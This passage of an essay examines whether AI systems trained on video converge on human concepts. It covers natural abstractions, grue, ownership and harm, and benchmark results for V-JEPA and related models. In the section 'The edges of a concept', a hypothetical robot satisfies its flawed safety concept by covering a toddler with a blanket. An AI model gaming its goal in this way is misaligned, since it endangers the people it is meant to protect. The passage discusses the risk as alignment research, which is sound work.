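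The fish experiments cover shape, size and animacy, which matter to almost any animal that moves around. Other concepts depend on a particular activity. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a paper hosted by the University of Chicago, gives the example of a chess pawn, a category that nobody would invent without already having the game, however much data they had about pieces of wood.

Unlike a tick, a video learner has no needs of its own and only has to predict. If its training clips show people playing chess, representing pawns helps it predict how the players' hands will move. So it has some reason to learn categories that matter to the people on screen, but just as much reason to learn ones that matter to nobody, such as the typical ways a hand-held camera shakes.

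### One kitchen, two cameras

Suppose two networks with the same design learn from the same kitchen. One receives colour video at 30 frames per second. The other receives 1,000 frames per second from a thermal camera, which records long-wave infrared radiation and so mainly shows how warm each surface is. The table gives the matches expected from how the cameras work.

| Category | Colour video | Thermal video | Match between the two? |
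|---|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | Shape and movement | Warm shape and movement | Mostly |
| Falling object | Visible against most backgrounds | Visible if warmer or colder than the background | For those objects |
| Hot pan | Indirect signs, such as steam or a cook's caution | Direct, though shiny steel gives misleading readings | Partly |
| Window | Transparent | Opaque, because glass blocks this radiation | No |
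| Ripe tomato | Red instead of green | Almost no difference | No |
| Recently touched surface | Usually no trace | A warm handprint that fades | No |

The categories match when both cameras capture the same information, such as where a person is standing. These are the cases where the theory of natural latents would predict agreement.

The difference in frame rate may matter as much as the infrared. A mug of hot tea takes 0.43 seconds to fall from a table 90 cm high, which is 13 frames of colour video and about 430 of thermal video. The colour video may show a whole mug in one frame and pieces in the next. The thermal video has 33 frames between those two, enough for the network to form several categories where we have only "break".

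But if each network processes 64 frames at a time, the colour clip lasts 2.1 seconds and the thermal clip only 0.064 seconds. A person walking at normal speed covers about 9 cm during the thermal clip, which is too short to show someone walking to the fridge or a pan cooling down. Engineers could fix this by skipping frames or giving the network a longer memory, so their choices would partly determine which concepts it could learn.

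A sensor less like human senses can also produce a closer match to human concepts. The kitchen robot's probe for "child" failed on the toddler under the blanket and on the walking doll. A thermal camera would show the doll at room temperature, while the toddler's warmth would soon show through a thin blanket. The thermal network would therefore match human judgments more easily in these two cases.

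A robot with both cameras would not necessarily connect what it learned from each. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bumblebees that have learned a pattern of scents on an artificial flower prefer the same pattern when they see it. But *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* found no such transfer between temperature patterns and visual ones, in either direction, although bees can learn both kinds. To be sure that the robot made the connection, engineers would have to train it to do so, for example by making its network predict one camera's image from the other's.

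### Many ways of sorting the same data

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone cannot settle which categories to use. Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules differ only on emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

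The usual reply is that enough data will override whatever assumptions a learner starts with. Bayes' rule shows when this is true. Let *G* be the "green" rule, *R* the "grue" rule and *D* the data:

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

The last fraction is the learner's starting preference between the two rules, and the one before it measures how much better one rule predicts the data. If one rule makes each observation twice as likely as its rival does, ten independent observations multiply the odds by 1,024, enough to outweigh a starting preference of a thousand to one for the rival. But "green" and "grue" give the same probability to everything people observe before 2030, so the earlier fraction stays at exactly 1, and observing more emeralds before then doesn't change the odds.

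A preference for simple rules won't necessarily lead a learner to choose "green" over "grue", because which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary the learner starts with. English speakers need a date to define "grue" but not "green". Goodman added a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

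A neural network's starting vocabulary is its design and training method. A network that computes colours from pixels usually receives no calendar date, so it would need extra information and machinery to classify colours differently from 2030 onward. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to expect that it would not learn "grue" itself.

A preference for simplicity works less well against categories that are as simple as ours, or simpler. Adults film most home videos of small children, so the child nearly always has an adult close by. "Child" and "small person with an adult nearby" fit this footage equally well, but they differ when a toddler wanders into the kitchen alone. "Low, unsteady mover" may well be simpler than "child", in which case a preference for simplicity favours the wrong category. More data does help with the first example, because footage from a fixed camera would include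 children on their own. The remaining danger is simple categories that agree with ours on everything anyone has filmed.

A critic with a background in physics argued in 2026 that even a gas, the standard example of natural abstraction, involves a choice by the observer. A few quantities such as energy and volume summarise the gas, and its entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit that summary. To calculate the entropy, physicists divide the molecules' possible positions and momenta into small cells and count those that fit. The result depends on the cell size, which classical physics does not determine.

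This shows less than it seems to. If *W* is the number of arrangements, the entropy is $k \ln W$, where *k* is a constant. Smaller cells multiply *W* by some factor *a*:

$$k \ln (aW) = k \ln W + k \ln a$$

Choosing different small cells adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of the gas, so entropy differences and temperature don't change. Observers who choose different cells will therefore agree about which way heat flows. They could disagree more seriously if they chose different large-scale quantities to track.

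The critic's argument about training data is more convincing. People chose much of V-JEPA 2's footage, and cameras record the wavelengths human eyes detect, at frame rates that suit human perception. If networks trained on such recordings form similar representations, this may reflect the human scale and selection of the data rather than a structure that every learner would find. A network that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics or of galaxies might form quite different categories. But the critic accepts that convergence may hold widely at scales relevant to people. A kitchen robot works at that scale, so the argument gives little reason to expect it to have alien concepts of cups and chairs.

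### Summaries finer than ours

Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter and motion with more useful ones, but our concept of a dog has hardly changed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* therefore argues that alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics and mathematics once AI systems surpass people. It considers them unlikely for everyday things like tables, trees and dogs, provided the system has learned to pick these out reliably. There may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use.

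Finer concepts also take more computing to use. Calculating a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics, for example, takes far more than with classical mechanics and gains nothing useful. But an advanced concept can make a hard problem easy, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, found chess concepts that people lacked. More computing power makes new concepts practical, but a learner still has reason to use a simple summary such as "cup" when only the cup's position matters. In a kitchen, a more powerful learner would probably keep the everyday concepts and add finer ones.

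An ontology finer than ours might still be able to express our everyday concepts even if it dropped them. A chemist who describes soup as a mixture of molecules can still say which bowl contains soup. Suppose a video learner sorts moving figures into 40 types, each entirely inside or entirely outside our concept "child". Then "child" is one of $2^{40}$ possible combinations of these types, about 1.1 trillion, but 40 yes-or-no answers, one for each type, are enough to identify it. With 40 million types, nobody could give that many answers, although a regular pattern among the types would reduce the number needed.

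If a system's types group together things that a human concept separates, no combination of those types can reproduce the concept. A learner whose finest category is "low, unsteady mover" puts some toddlers and old dogs into the same type, so it cannot build "child" out of its types, however many it has. According to Wentworth, if a faithful translation of a human concept is very long in a system's internal language, putting that concept into the system requires very high precision.

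The discussion below his post considers an extreme case, an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It simulates every particle in people, but none of its calculations use concepts like "person" or "company". One commenter sees no problem, because the AI could work out what people would call a company by predicting their answers. Another replies that this is safe only while there is a person whose answers it can predict. When the AI acts with nobody present, there is no real answer to "would a person accept this?", so it has to rely on its own stand-in for a person. Training has tested that stand-in only where real people could supply the answer, so predicting answers works for questions that people actually answer but may fail for the rest.

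No real system would have enough computing power to simulate a kitchen in this way, and Wentworth doesn't expect one to. A third commenter doubts that a system with completely alien concepts would be dangerous. The commenter argues that it couldn't understand our books or equations, so it would have to develop science from scratch, which takes time and experiments. If it shared enough concepts to use our science, the commenter adds, it could probably understand our values too. That last inference seems doubtful for a system that learns from video, because it might share our concepts of force and weight without ever having encountered a promise.

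### The edges of a concept

Suppose the robot's concept "the child is safe" agrees with ours in 999 of every 1,000 ordinary situations. A robot that follows a fixed routine will seldom meet an exception, but a robot that compares 10,000 plans will probably misjudge about ten of them. If it picks the plan that scores best by its own concept, those ten have an advantage, because a plan that only appears safe can leave out the work of making the child safe. For example, if the robot doesn't count a toddler under a blanket as a child, the quickest way for it to have no "child" near the stove is to drop a blanket over the toddler who is there.

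In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. These people set up huge anteater farms, release the animals beside the ant colonies and spear them. The ants could never have ruled this out in advance, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people in every field, to have options that fit our concepts just as badly. No current video learner is near that level, but the plan with the blanket doesn't require that much ability.

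Proponents of the convergence view can answer with Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are discrete, so a system with roughly the right concept has the right one. The system could then ask about uncertain cases such as the seventeen-year-old. This answer fails if the system's goal depends on a substitute like "small person with an adult nearby", which training never separated from the real concept.

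Training on unusual cases can separate some of these substitutes, but Yudkowsky argues in his list for MIRI that it corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. If the robot's world model treats a toddler under a blanket as laundry, the robot makes a wrong prediction when she crawls out, and training can reduce that error. But if its goal covers only children it can see, the robot could learn exactly what a child is, correctly predict that she is still under the blanket, and leave her there without making a prediction error that training could reduce.

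## The case that only some human concepts can be learned without language

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about most of this subject, but both expect an AI to have more trouble with human values than with trees or electrons. The partial-overlap view makes this difference its main claim. Almost every video clip contains evidence about objects, surfaces and motion, whereas the concepts of promise, ownership, consent and harm depend on language, shared practices or human drives.

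Some concepts can be learned only partly without language. Sight is enough to tell a toddler from a dog, but law and custom decide whether a seventeen-year-old is a child. When Britain lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, people aged 18 to 20 stopped being minors overnight without looking any different. Everyday categories also involve value judgments, since people's idea of a normal example depends on both what is common and what they think is good. The partial-overlap view is therefore best read as a claim about how much of a concept can be learned without language.

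### The argument from use

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that words get their meaning from how people use them in "language games", the social activities that talking is part of. In 2023 Chris Leong had the language model GPT-4 use this idea to argue against Wentworth's hypothesis, and posted the essay as an experiment, titled *Wittgenstein’s Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The essay argues that human concepts differ between cultures and change over time, so there is no fixed set for other minds to converge on. It gives the example of ownership, which some societies treat as individual and others as communal.

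The essay is thin, but the discussion below it is more useful. Wentworth replied that Wittgenstein had overlooked the difference between words and concepts. The same word can stand for different concepts in different settings, and the hypothesis is "ultimately about concepts, not words". This answers much of the essay, since an outsider could learn both kinds of ownership and notice that people use one word for them. Another commenter defended Wittgenstein by arguing that even if words and concepts are distinct, the concepts people use depend partly on which features of the world are useful to them when they talk.

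How much the lack of language matters for a given concept depends on what corrects a mistake. Someone who takes a glass door for an open doorway will find out by walking into it, even if nobody comments. If they believe that a coat on a library chair reserves it all day, they will learn otherwise only when another reader moves the coat and sits down. Readers set the time limit by objecting, explaining and giving way, and they may change it next year even if the coat and chair stay the same.

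Wittgenstein's own example, which also came up in the discussion, is the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12. Most people would continue with 14. But the rule

$$2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)(n-6)$$

produces the same first six numbers and then 734. A teacher can explain which rule she means, but the pupil has to interpret the explanation too, so on Wittgenstein's account people learn to continue correctly through training. One commenter thought that this went a bit too far, because sane people say 14 every time. A preference for simple rules could explain their agreement, as it did for "green" and "grue". It can't explain agreement about the coat, because a limit of twenty minutes is no simpler than one of thirty.

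People can correct each other without words, and video can capture some of this, such as a frown. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that from early in human history approval and disapproval passed on norms by working as reinforcement and punishment. But the paper uses "norm" in a minimal sense, for any regularity in behaviour, and a video learner needs more than the regularity to work out the reason for it. If nobody ever takes anything from the top shelf of a shared kitchen, the shelf may be too high to reach, or everything on it may belong to one person. The difference shows in how others react when somebody does take something. The learner therefore needs footage of people breaking the norm, which is rarer when the norm works well.

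One participant in the Wittgenstein discussion suggested, as a compromise, that natural abstractions provide a set of possible norms and each community chooses among them. If so, an AI learning from video might grasp the general pattern of ownership, that certain things go with certain people, who can let others use them. It would still have to learn what counts as permission in a particular household.

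Wentworth's theory allows for such concepts. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who works on AI safety and neuroscience, once doubted that anyone could describe honesty, or even daytime, in terms of objects located in space. Wentworth answered that a natural abstraction need not be an object in one place. Light meters all over a town will indicate whether it is day, so the information is redundant in the sense his theory requires. Information about ownership is redundant too, but it is mostly found in people's memories and in what they say. The owner of a pan, her flatmates and the aunt who gave it to her could all tell you whose it is, while the pan itself may have no sign of its owner. A system that can ask people therefore has good access to this information, but a system with only a camera has to infer it from behaviour.

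### Drives that footage does not supply

Byrnes expects a gap for a different reason. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025), he divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns a world model from scratch by finding patterns in sensory input. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce drives such as hunger and the desire to be liked or admired. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes such social instincts as "upstream of" compassion, friendship, norm-following and the sense of justice.

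According to Byrnes, people learn what an insult is the same way they learn what a chair is, and only the reaction to insults is innate. This leaves the puzzle of how the reaction becomes connected to the learned concept. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. A genetically specified circuit has to respond to it, even though the genome contains no information about Rita, politics, or which neurons will come to represent them.

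Goslings show how evolution might solve a simpler version of the puzzle. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and afterwards follows it around. Byrnes proposes that an inborn detector, crude enough to accept a boot or a box, trains a more discerning learned detector to recognise whatever is in view. After those hours the training stops, and the gosling is attached to that particular goose or boot. The inborn detector only has to indicate, at the right time, which visible object is important, so it doesn't need a detailed concept of a mother.

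Byrnes suggests that in people, the inborn circuits detect what others feel through overlapping neural activity. When you see a man take a punch to the stomach, some of the same neurons fire as when you take one yourself, and you cringe faintly. The circuits can use the cringe as a sign of what he feels and produce sympathy or, if he is a rival, pleasure.

Byrnes's evidence that the drives are innate is mixed. He observes that small children want admiration even when it gets them nothing, and that an adult would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for their career. Neither observation rules out early learning. Studies showing that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control social behaviour in rodents are firmer evidence, but only for behaviour simpler than a sense of justice. Byrnes presents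 his accounts of particular instincts as sketches of the kind of mechanism to look for.

A system that learns from video could predict well that a punched man will double over. But it has no bodily reactions, so it lacks an inner signal that a burn, an insult and a broken promise have something in common. Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* treats valence, roughly the brain's assessment of something as good or bad, as a kind of sense data from inside the body that also affects what people believe. People can thus draw on how harm feels when they form the concept of harm. A video learner has to construct the concept from winces, tears and people backing away, which are unreliable signs. Guests cry at weddings, footballers fake injuries, and a family breathing carbon monoxide may only look sleepy.

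Someone can lack a drive and still have the related concept. Byrnes notes that some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire to be admired, yet such people can understand admiration well enough to exploit it. However, they grew up among people who talked about it. Perhaps social concepts can be learned through either drives or language, in which case a learner with silent footage and no drives would have neither.

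Psychologists also disagree about how much is inborn. According to the book review *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, infants attend selectively to faces, emotional expressions and intentional movements, and Heyes thinks even a very slight bias of this kind can be enough to start social learning. Brady and Crockett (2024), in *Norm Psychology in the Digital Age*, explain that on her account culture shapes both which norms people have and how they think and feel about norms in general. If she is right, engineers might only need to give a system a small bias towards faces and a long period of living with people who correct it. If Byrnes is right, they may have to reproduce drives that nobody has yet described in enough detail to program.

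### Perception before language

LeCun puts perception first. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he describes what a baby learns before she can talk. In her first few months she learns, largely by watching, that the world is three-dimensional and that hidden objects still exist. At around nine months she learns that unsupported objects fall. LeCun regards common sense as a collection of such models of the world, which indicate what is likely, plausible or impossible. He gave perception the same priority in a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, calling for systems that learn world models from sensory input and intuitive physics from video.

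More abstract concepts would come from stacking JEPAs, as H-JEPA does. LeCun's example is a cook making crêpes. The lowest level tracks the exact path of the cook's hands, which it can predict only for a moment. A higher level represents pouring a ladle of batter. A still higher level represents the whole activity and can predict, without being told the word "crêpe", that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, fry the batter and flip the crêpe.

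If this works for cooking, further levels might cover having friends to dinner or returning a favour, and language would then add names to categories that the system already had. The argument is weakest here, because a camera can record a whole recipe, but what makes something a favour may be a conversation that happened months earlier. The comparison with babies is also less helpful here than it is for falling objects, because a baby has drives of her own and caregivers who respond to her. LeCun doesn't expect observation to supply everything either, since his proposed design includes a hard-wired module for basic drives.

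### The borrowed pan and the stolen pan

Suppose a fixed camera films a shared kitchen day and night, without sound. One evening a visitor takes a cast-iron pan from the shelf, puts it in her bag and leaves. The owner had agreed to this by text message an hour earlier. On another evening a visitor does the same without asking anyone. Suppose also that the two clips are identical.

An encoder that receives only the clip must give both the same representation:

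$$x_A = x_B \;\Rightarrow\; E(x_A) = E(x_B)$$

More training cannot change this, and a person who saw only the clips couldn't tell them apart either. But the system might still learn that there are two kinds of taking, if what happens afterwards depends on the kind. With *y* for the later footage, prediction can reward the distinction only if

$$P(y \mid x, \text{borrowed}) \neq P(y \mid x, \text{stolen})$$

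To see how much later footage could contribute, suppose that the owner agreed in 90% of such cases. A week later, 20% of borrowed pans and 95% of stolen ones are still missing. When a pan is missing, the owner searches the cupboards in 5% of the loans and 50% of the thefts. If the camera shows a missing pan and a search, the odds in favour of a loan are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.20}{0.95} \times \frac{0.05}{0.50} \approx 0.19$$

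or about a 16% chance of a loan and 84% of a theft. A system that kept track of this could predict an argument when the visitor next comes to dinner, so the distinction would improve its forecasts.

For this to happen, the system has to connect the visitor taking the pan with the owner searching for it. At 30 frames per second, a week of video is about 18 million frames, and a network that processes 64 at a time will never receive both events together. Sampling one frame a minute would cut this to 10,080 frames, but might miss the visitor taking the pan. The system also has to recognise the pan, the visitor and the owner when they appear again.

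Even with a perfect memory, an AI system learning from video might not form human categories. The table shows what the camera might record after five versions of the same clip.

| What happened | Is the pan back within a week? | Does the owner search? | What people would call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan, returned on time | Yes | No | Borrowing |
| A loan that both people forget | No | Yes, when she wants to cook | Borrowing |
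| A gift | No | No | Neither |
| Taken for good without asking, and never missed | No | No | Theft |
| Taken without asking, and put back before the owner notices | Yes | No | People disagree |

A gift and an unnoticed theft can look the same on video, as can an ordinary loan and one taken secretly and returned. A loan that the borrower forgets to return looks like a typical theft. A system trained to predict this footage would tend to learn categories such as "thing that will come back" and "missing thing that somebody wants". These would agree with ours in many ordinary cases, but ours depend on whether the owner consented and what the taker intended. Under English law, for instance, taking something is theft only if the taker intends to deprive the owner of it permanently.

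The system could tell all five cases apart only if the camera recorded the agreement itself or enough later behaviour to reveal it. A nod across the kitchen might be enough if the system had seen many nods and what followed them. The text message would help only if the camera could see the screen and the system could read it, which would require language.

### What people leave in the footage

Few real training sets resemble the kitchen camera's recordings. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract quoted on Language Log, and people made much of that video for others to watch. The best argument for the convergence view against the borrowing example is that such footage already reflects many of the ways people sort things, so a system might pick up social concepts from it without labels.

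Editing alone could solve the problem of the long wait. A film director showing a theft will cut from the hand on the pan to the owner's face, which puts the two events seconds apart. People with doorbell cameras are more likely to upload the clip of a stranger taking a parcel than the hundred clips in which nothing happens. The settings also contain signs of ownership. Shops have tills and security tags, bicycles have locks, and office workers write their names on their lunch. A learner that predicts how people behave around such things has evidence about ownership that the pan alone does not provide.

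Video also carries speech. If people talk during half the running time of a million hours of video, at 150 words a minute, the soundtrack contains about 4.5 billion words. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would take over 600 years to hear that many. A system trained on this soundtrack might well learn what a promise is, but it would have learned partly from language. V-JEPA 2 receives only pixels, so the only language in its input is visual, such as moving lips, subtitles and shop signs.

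These traces are a good reason to expect that video learners trained on internet footage will share more social concepts than the kitchen example suggests. But a match that comes from such traces, like one that comes from the human selection of V-JEPA 2's clips, is only weak evidence that the concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense. The same doubt applies where vision models come to resemble language models (discussed in a later section). If a robot company trained a model only on recordings from its own warehouses, many of the traces would be missing, and a match that depended on them might disappear.

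Social concepts also leave uneven traces in video. Thieves in films glance over their shoulders and wear gloves, so a system may learn to recognize theft by those behaviors instead of by the lack of consent, and it would then misjudge the visitor with the pan. People film shoplifting more often than they film someone keeping a promise after ten years. Cameras capture little of private agreements or of slow harms such as lead poisoning. Systems that learn from video are therefore likely to do best on social concepts that people act out in public, and worst on those that depend on what somebody privately agreed to or felt.

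The convergence, divergence and partial-overlap views differ on several questions that experiments can address:

1. **Does video teach a system about objects and physics?** Both the convergence view and the partial-overlap view require this. If it fails even for solid objects, there is little reason to expect success with promises.
2. **Do different learners converge?** On the convergence view they should, increasingly so as they improve. On the divergence view they should stay apart.
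3. **Do their categories match ours?** On the partial-overlap view, the match should be close for physical categories and poor for social ones.
4. **Does acting change the result?** A system that moves things and receives correction gets evidence that a spectator lacks. If the argument from use is right, correction by people should matter most for social concepts.

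## Whether video models learn objects and physics as people do

Of all human concepts, a model that learns from video is most likely to share our concept of an object. A robot can hardly have our concept of a child if it doesn't expect a toddler who crawls behind the sofa to still be there.

### Measuring surprise

Psychologists who study infants use a method called *violation of expectation*. An infant watches two short scenes that differ in a single event. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side, and in the other it never comes out. If infants look longer at the second scene, psychologists conclude that the infants expected the ball to keep existing. Infants might also look longer at a scene because they prefer how it looks, so experimenters usually show similar, ordinary scenes first until the infant loses interest.

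With a network that predicts video, researchers can calculate surprise directly. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this for V-JEPA. The network receives some frames of a clip and predicts a representation of the frames that come next. The software then encodes the frames that really follow and measures how far the prediction was from them:

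$$S_t = \lVert P(E(\text{frames up to } t)) - \bar E(\text{frames after } t) \rVert_1$$

*E*, *P* and $\bar E$ are V-JEPA's encoder, predictor and target encoder. The software repeats this calculation along the whole clip and averages the results. It then labels the clip with the higher average in each pair as the impossible one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the example of the ball and the screen, with invented numbers, the ball should be back in view for the last second of a four-second clip. The two clips are identical until then, so the error is the same for both, say 0.50. If the error stays at 0.50 when the ball reappears but rises to 0.62 when it doesn't, the averages over the full clips are 0.50 and 0.53. This counts as a success on the test, although the difference is small and any other source of error could hide it.

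This method uses no labels or further training, so it avoids the main weakness of a probe. If V-JEPA's prediction error rises when the ball fails to appear, its own prediction must have included something like a ball.

### What V-JEPA expects of objects

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of videos. It picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which consists of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. They compared it with 20 copies of the network with random weights, because some test videos contain clues, such as differences in brightness or movement, that even an untrained network can detect.

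Garrido and colleagues compared individual properties using a smaller version of V-JEPA, trained only on tutorial videos. The table lists the properties on which this model scored significantly better than the untrained networks.

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden objects still exist | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
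| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for solidity (objects don't pass through each other), collision or colour constancy, or on InfLevel for solidity or gravity. The solidity results are a problem for the partial-overlap view, because "solid" is one of the concepts a video learner should share with us if that view is right. V-JEPA did best on tests involving a single object and worst on tests of how objects interact.

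This may be because interactions between objects are too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the frame rate. Another possible reason is that V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, and the right answer in the InfLevel scenes on gravity and solidity depends on an earlier event. Garrido and colleagues add that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

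The scores are also a best case, because the researchers tried several context lengths for each property and reported the highest accuracy. They did the same for every system they compared, so this doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead. But a robot couldn't choose the best length this way, because it wouldn't have the correct answers to check against.

When Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, it still scored above 70% on every property they considered. But they kept the amount of computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through each hour about 2,000 times, far more repetition of the same scenes than a child gets. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount. A network trained only on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hand movements, scored close to chance.

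The training task mattered less. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, and a network with 115 million weights still scored over 85%. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without inborn knowledge of objects, which some psychologists think infants must have. Their result shows that such knowledge isn't necessary for passing this test, but it can't show how infants do it.

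V-JEPA did at least as well on every property as people who had judged IntPhys videos online. Both did worse when the impossible event took place behind an obstacle, and in those scenes they tended to do worse under the same conditions. This is the best evidence so far that a video learner and people have similar expectations about objects, though only in very simple scenes.

### The harder test

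IntPhys 2, released in 2025, has moving shadows, changing light, more natural obstacles and, in some clips, a moving camera. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* to test whether V-JEPA would do better if it learned from the kind of video a child sees. They trained the model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The table compares the result with three other networks and with people.

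| System | What it learned from | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours of varied video | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera video | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 0.54 |
| People | | 0.96 |

The figure for people, 96.44% before rounding, comes from the team that created IntPhys 2. The last V-JEPA in the table is the network from Garrido and colleagues that was trained on 128 hours of video and scored above 70% on the older test. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 3,700 times as much video as the SAYCam network but did hardly any better.

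These results don't show whether the networks lack the concepts or surprise is a poor way of detecting them. Su and colleagues plotted the error frame by frame and found that the curves for the possible and impossible clips were nearly the same. When the difference is that small, slight noise can determine which average is higher. So a network might register a vanished object and still fail the test if shadows and camera movement add more to the error than the missing object does.

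Punzo, Caselli and colleagues used probes on the same test in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026). For each of six video networks, they trained probes on 604 clips labelled possible or impossible and tested them on 204 others. With the strongest probe, which could follow the order of events in a clip, VideoMAE reached 73.9%, the best result in the study, followed by V-JEPA 2 with 66.0%.

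Their scoring differs from that of Su and colleagues. IntPhys 2 groups its clips into scenes of four, two possible and two impossible. Punzo and colleagues counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips received higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Four clips in random order would pass one time in six:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

73.9% is much further above chance than it looks, but it isn't comparable to the 54% or the 96% in the table. The figure is also uncertain. The test set had only 51 scenes, so each counts for about two percentage points, and V-JEPA 2's results had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across three training runs of the same probe.

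Punzo and colleagues checked what the probes relied on. When they shuffled the labels before training, the score fell to between 8% and 20%, as expected from guessing. Replacing each clip with a single repeated frame lowered every network's score by at least 35 points. Shuffling the order of the frames left V-JEPA 2.1's score unchanged but lowered the others by 16 to 27 points. The probe for V-JEPA 2.1 therefore seems to have used clues that don't depend on the order of events. A person watching the shuffled clips could hardly tell whether an object had vanished or had not yet appeared.

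Their second test used pairs of similar videos, one possible and one impossible, and the probe had to classify both correctly. The probe on V-JEPA succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet more than half of these pairs came from InfLevel, where V-JEPA's own surprise had reached only 62%, and most of the rest came from GRASP, where it had reached only 66%.

One explanation is that V-JEPA's representation contains the relevant facts but its prediction error hardly reflects them. Another is that the probe learned what impossible events look like in these particular collections, since its 2,965 training pairs came from the same sources as the test pairs. Training a probe on GRASP and testing it on InfLevel would help decide between these explanations. A probe that only took a weighted sum of the numbers in V-JEPA's representation got 47.5%, so if the representation does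 distinguish possible from impossible events, detecting the difference requires a more complex probe.

In experiments by Garrido and colleagues, the prediction error of VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, barely distinguished possible from impossible clips. They took this as evidence for predicting representations instead. But the probes recovered nearly as much from networks of the VideoMAE family as from V-JEPA, so these networks probably do encode much of what matters about objects. A missing ball adds little to their prediction error because it changes only a few hundred pixels, while the error covers the whole picture.

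### Finding an object by nudging one patch

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford describe a system whose predictions show more directly what it treats as an object. They trained it on 868 hours of video, roughly three months of a child's waking life, from cameras worn by 34 children aged from about five months to five years. They call the system a Zero-shot World Model because it performs tasks without examples or labels for them.

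The network is trained on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the small squares that make up the second, and it has to predict the pixels in the rest. It can copy the scene's appearance from the first frame, so the few squares from the second mainly add information about how things, or the camera, have moved.

Once the model is trained, the researchers can supply these squares themselves to find out which part of a picture belongs to a mug.

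1. They give the network the picture as its first frame.
2. They take one small square from the side of the mug and place it slightly to the right in the second frame, which is otherwise hidden.
3. The network fills in the rest of the second frame. In its training video the side of a mug moved together with the handle and the rim, so it usually draws the whole mug further to the right and leaves the table where it was.
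4. The software compares this prediction with one made without the nudge and marks every pixel that has moved. Those pixels are the object.

This procedure uses no labels and defines an object as whatever moves together, which is close to how psychologists think infants conceive of objects. It also comes close to testing causal use, although the experimenters change the input rather than the network's internal encoding. Unlike a probe, it shows that the network itself predicts that the mug will move as a unit.

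In one test, the system marked out whole objects in photographs about as well as Mask2Former, a program trained on many hand-drawn outlines, and slightly worse than SAM2, which was trained on even more. Given two pictures taken from slightly different positions, it judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child was almost as good at most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once and in order of the child's age.

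Aw and colleagues also filmed a hand pushing, lifting or pulling one or two objects, and tested whether the network predicted the result. It was right nearly every time on almost all of the five kinds of event, such as what happens to an object when the hand removes its support. So was V-JEPA 2, but a version of V-JEPA 2 trained only on the children's video was not. The test was easy, however, because the researchers gave the network the hand's final position and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

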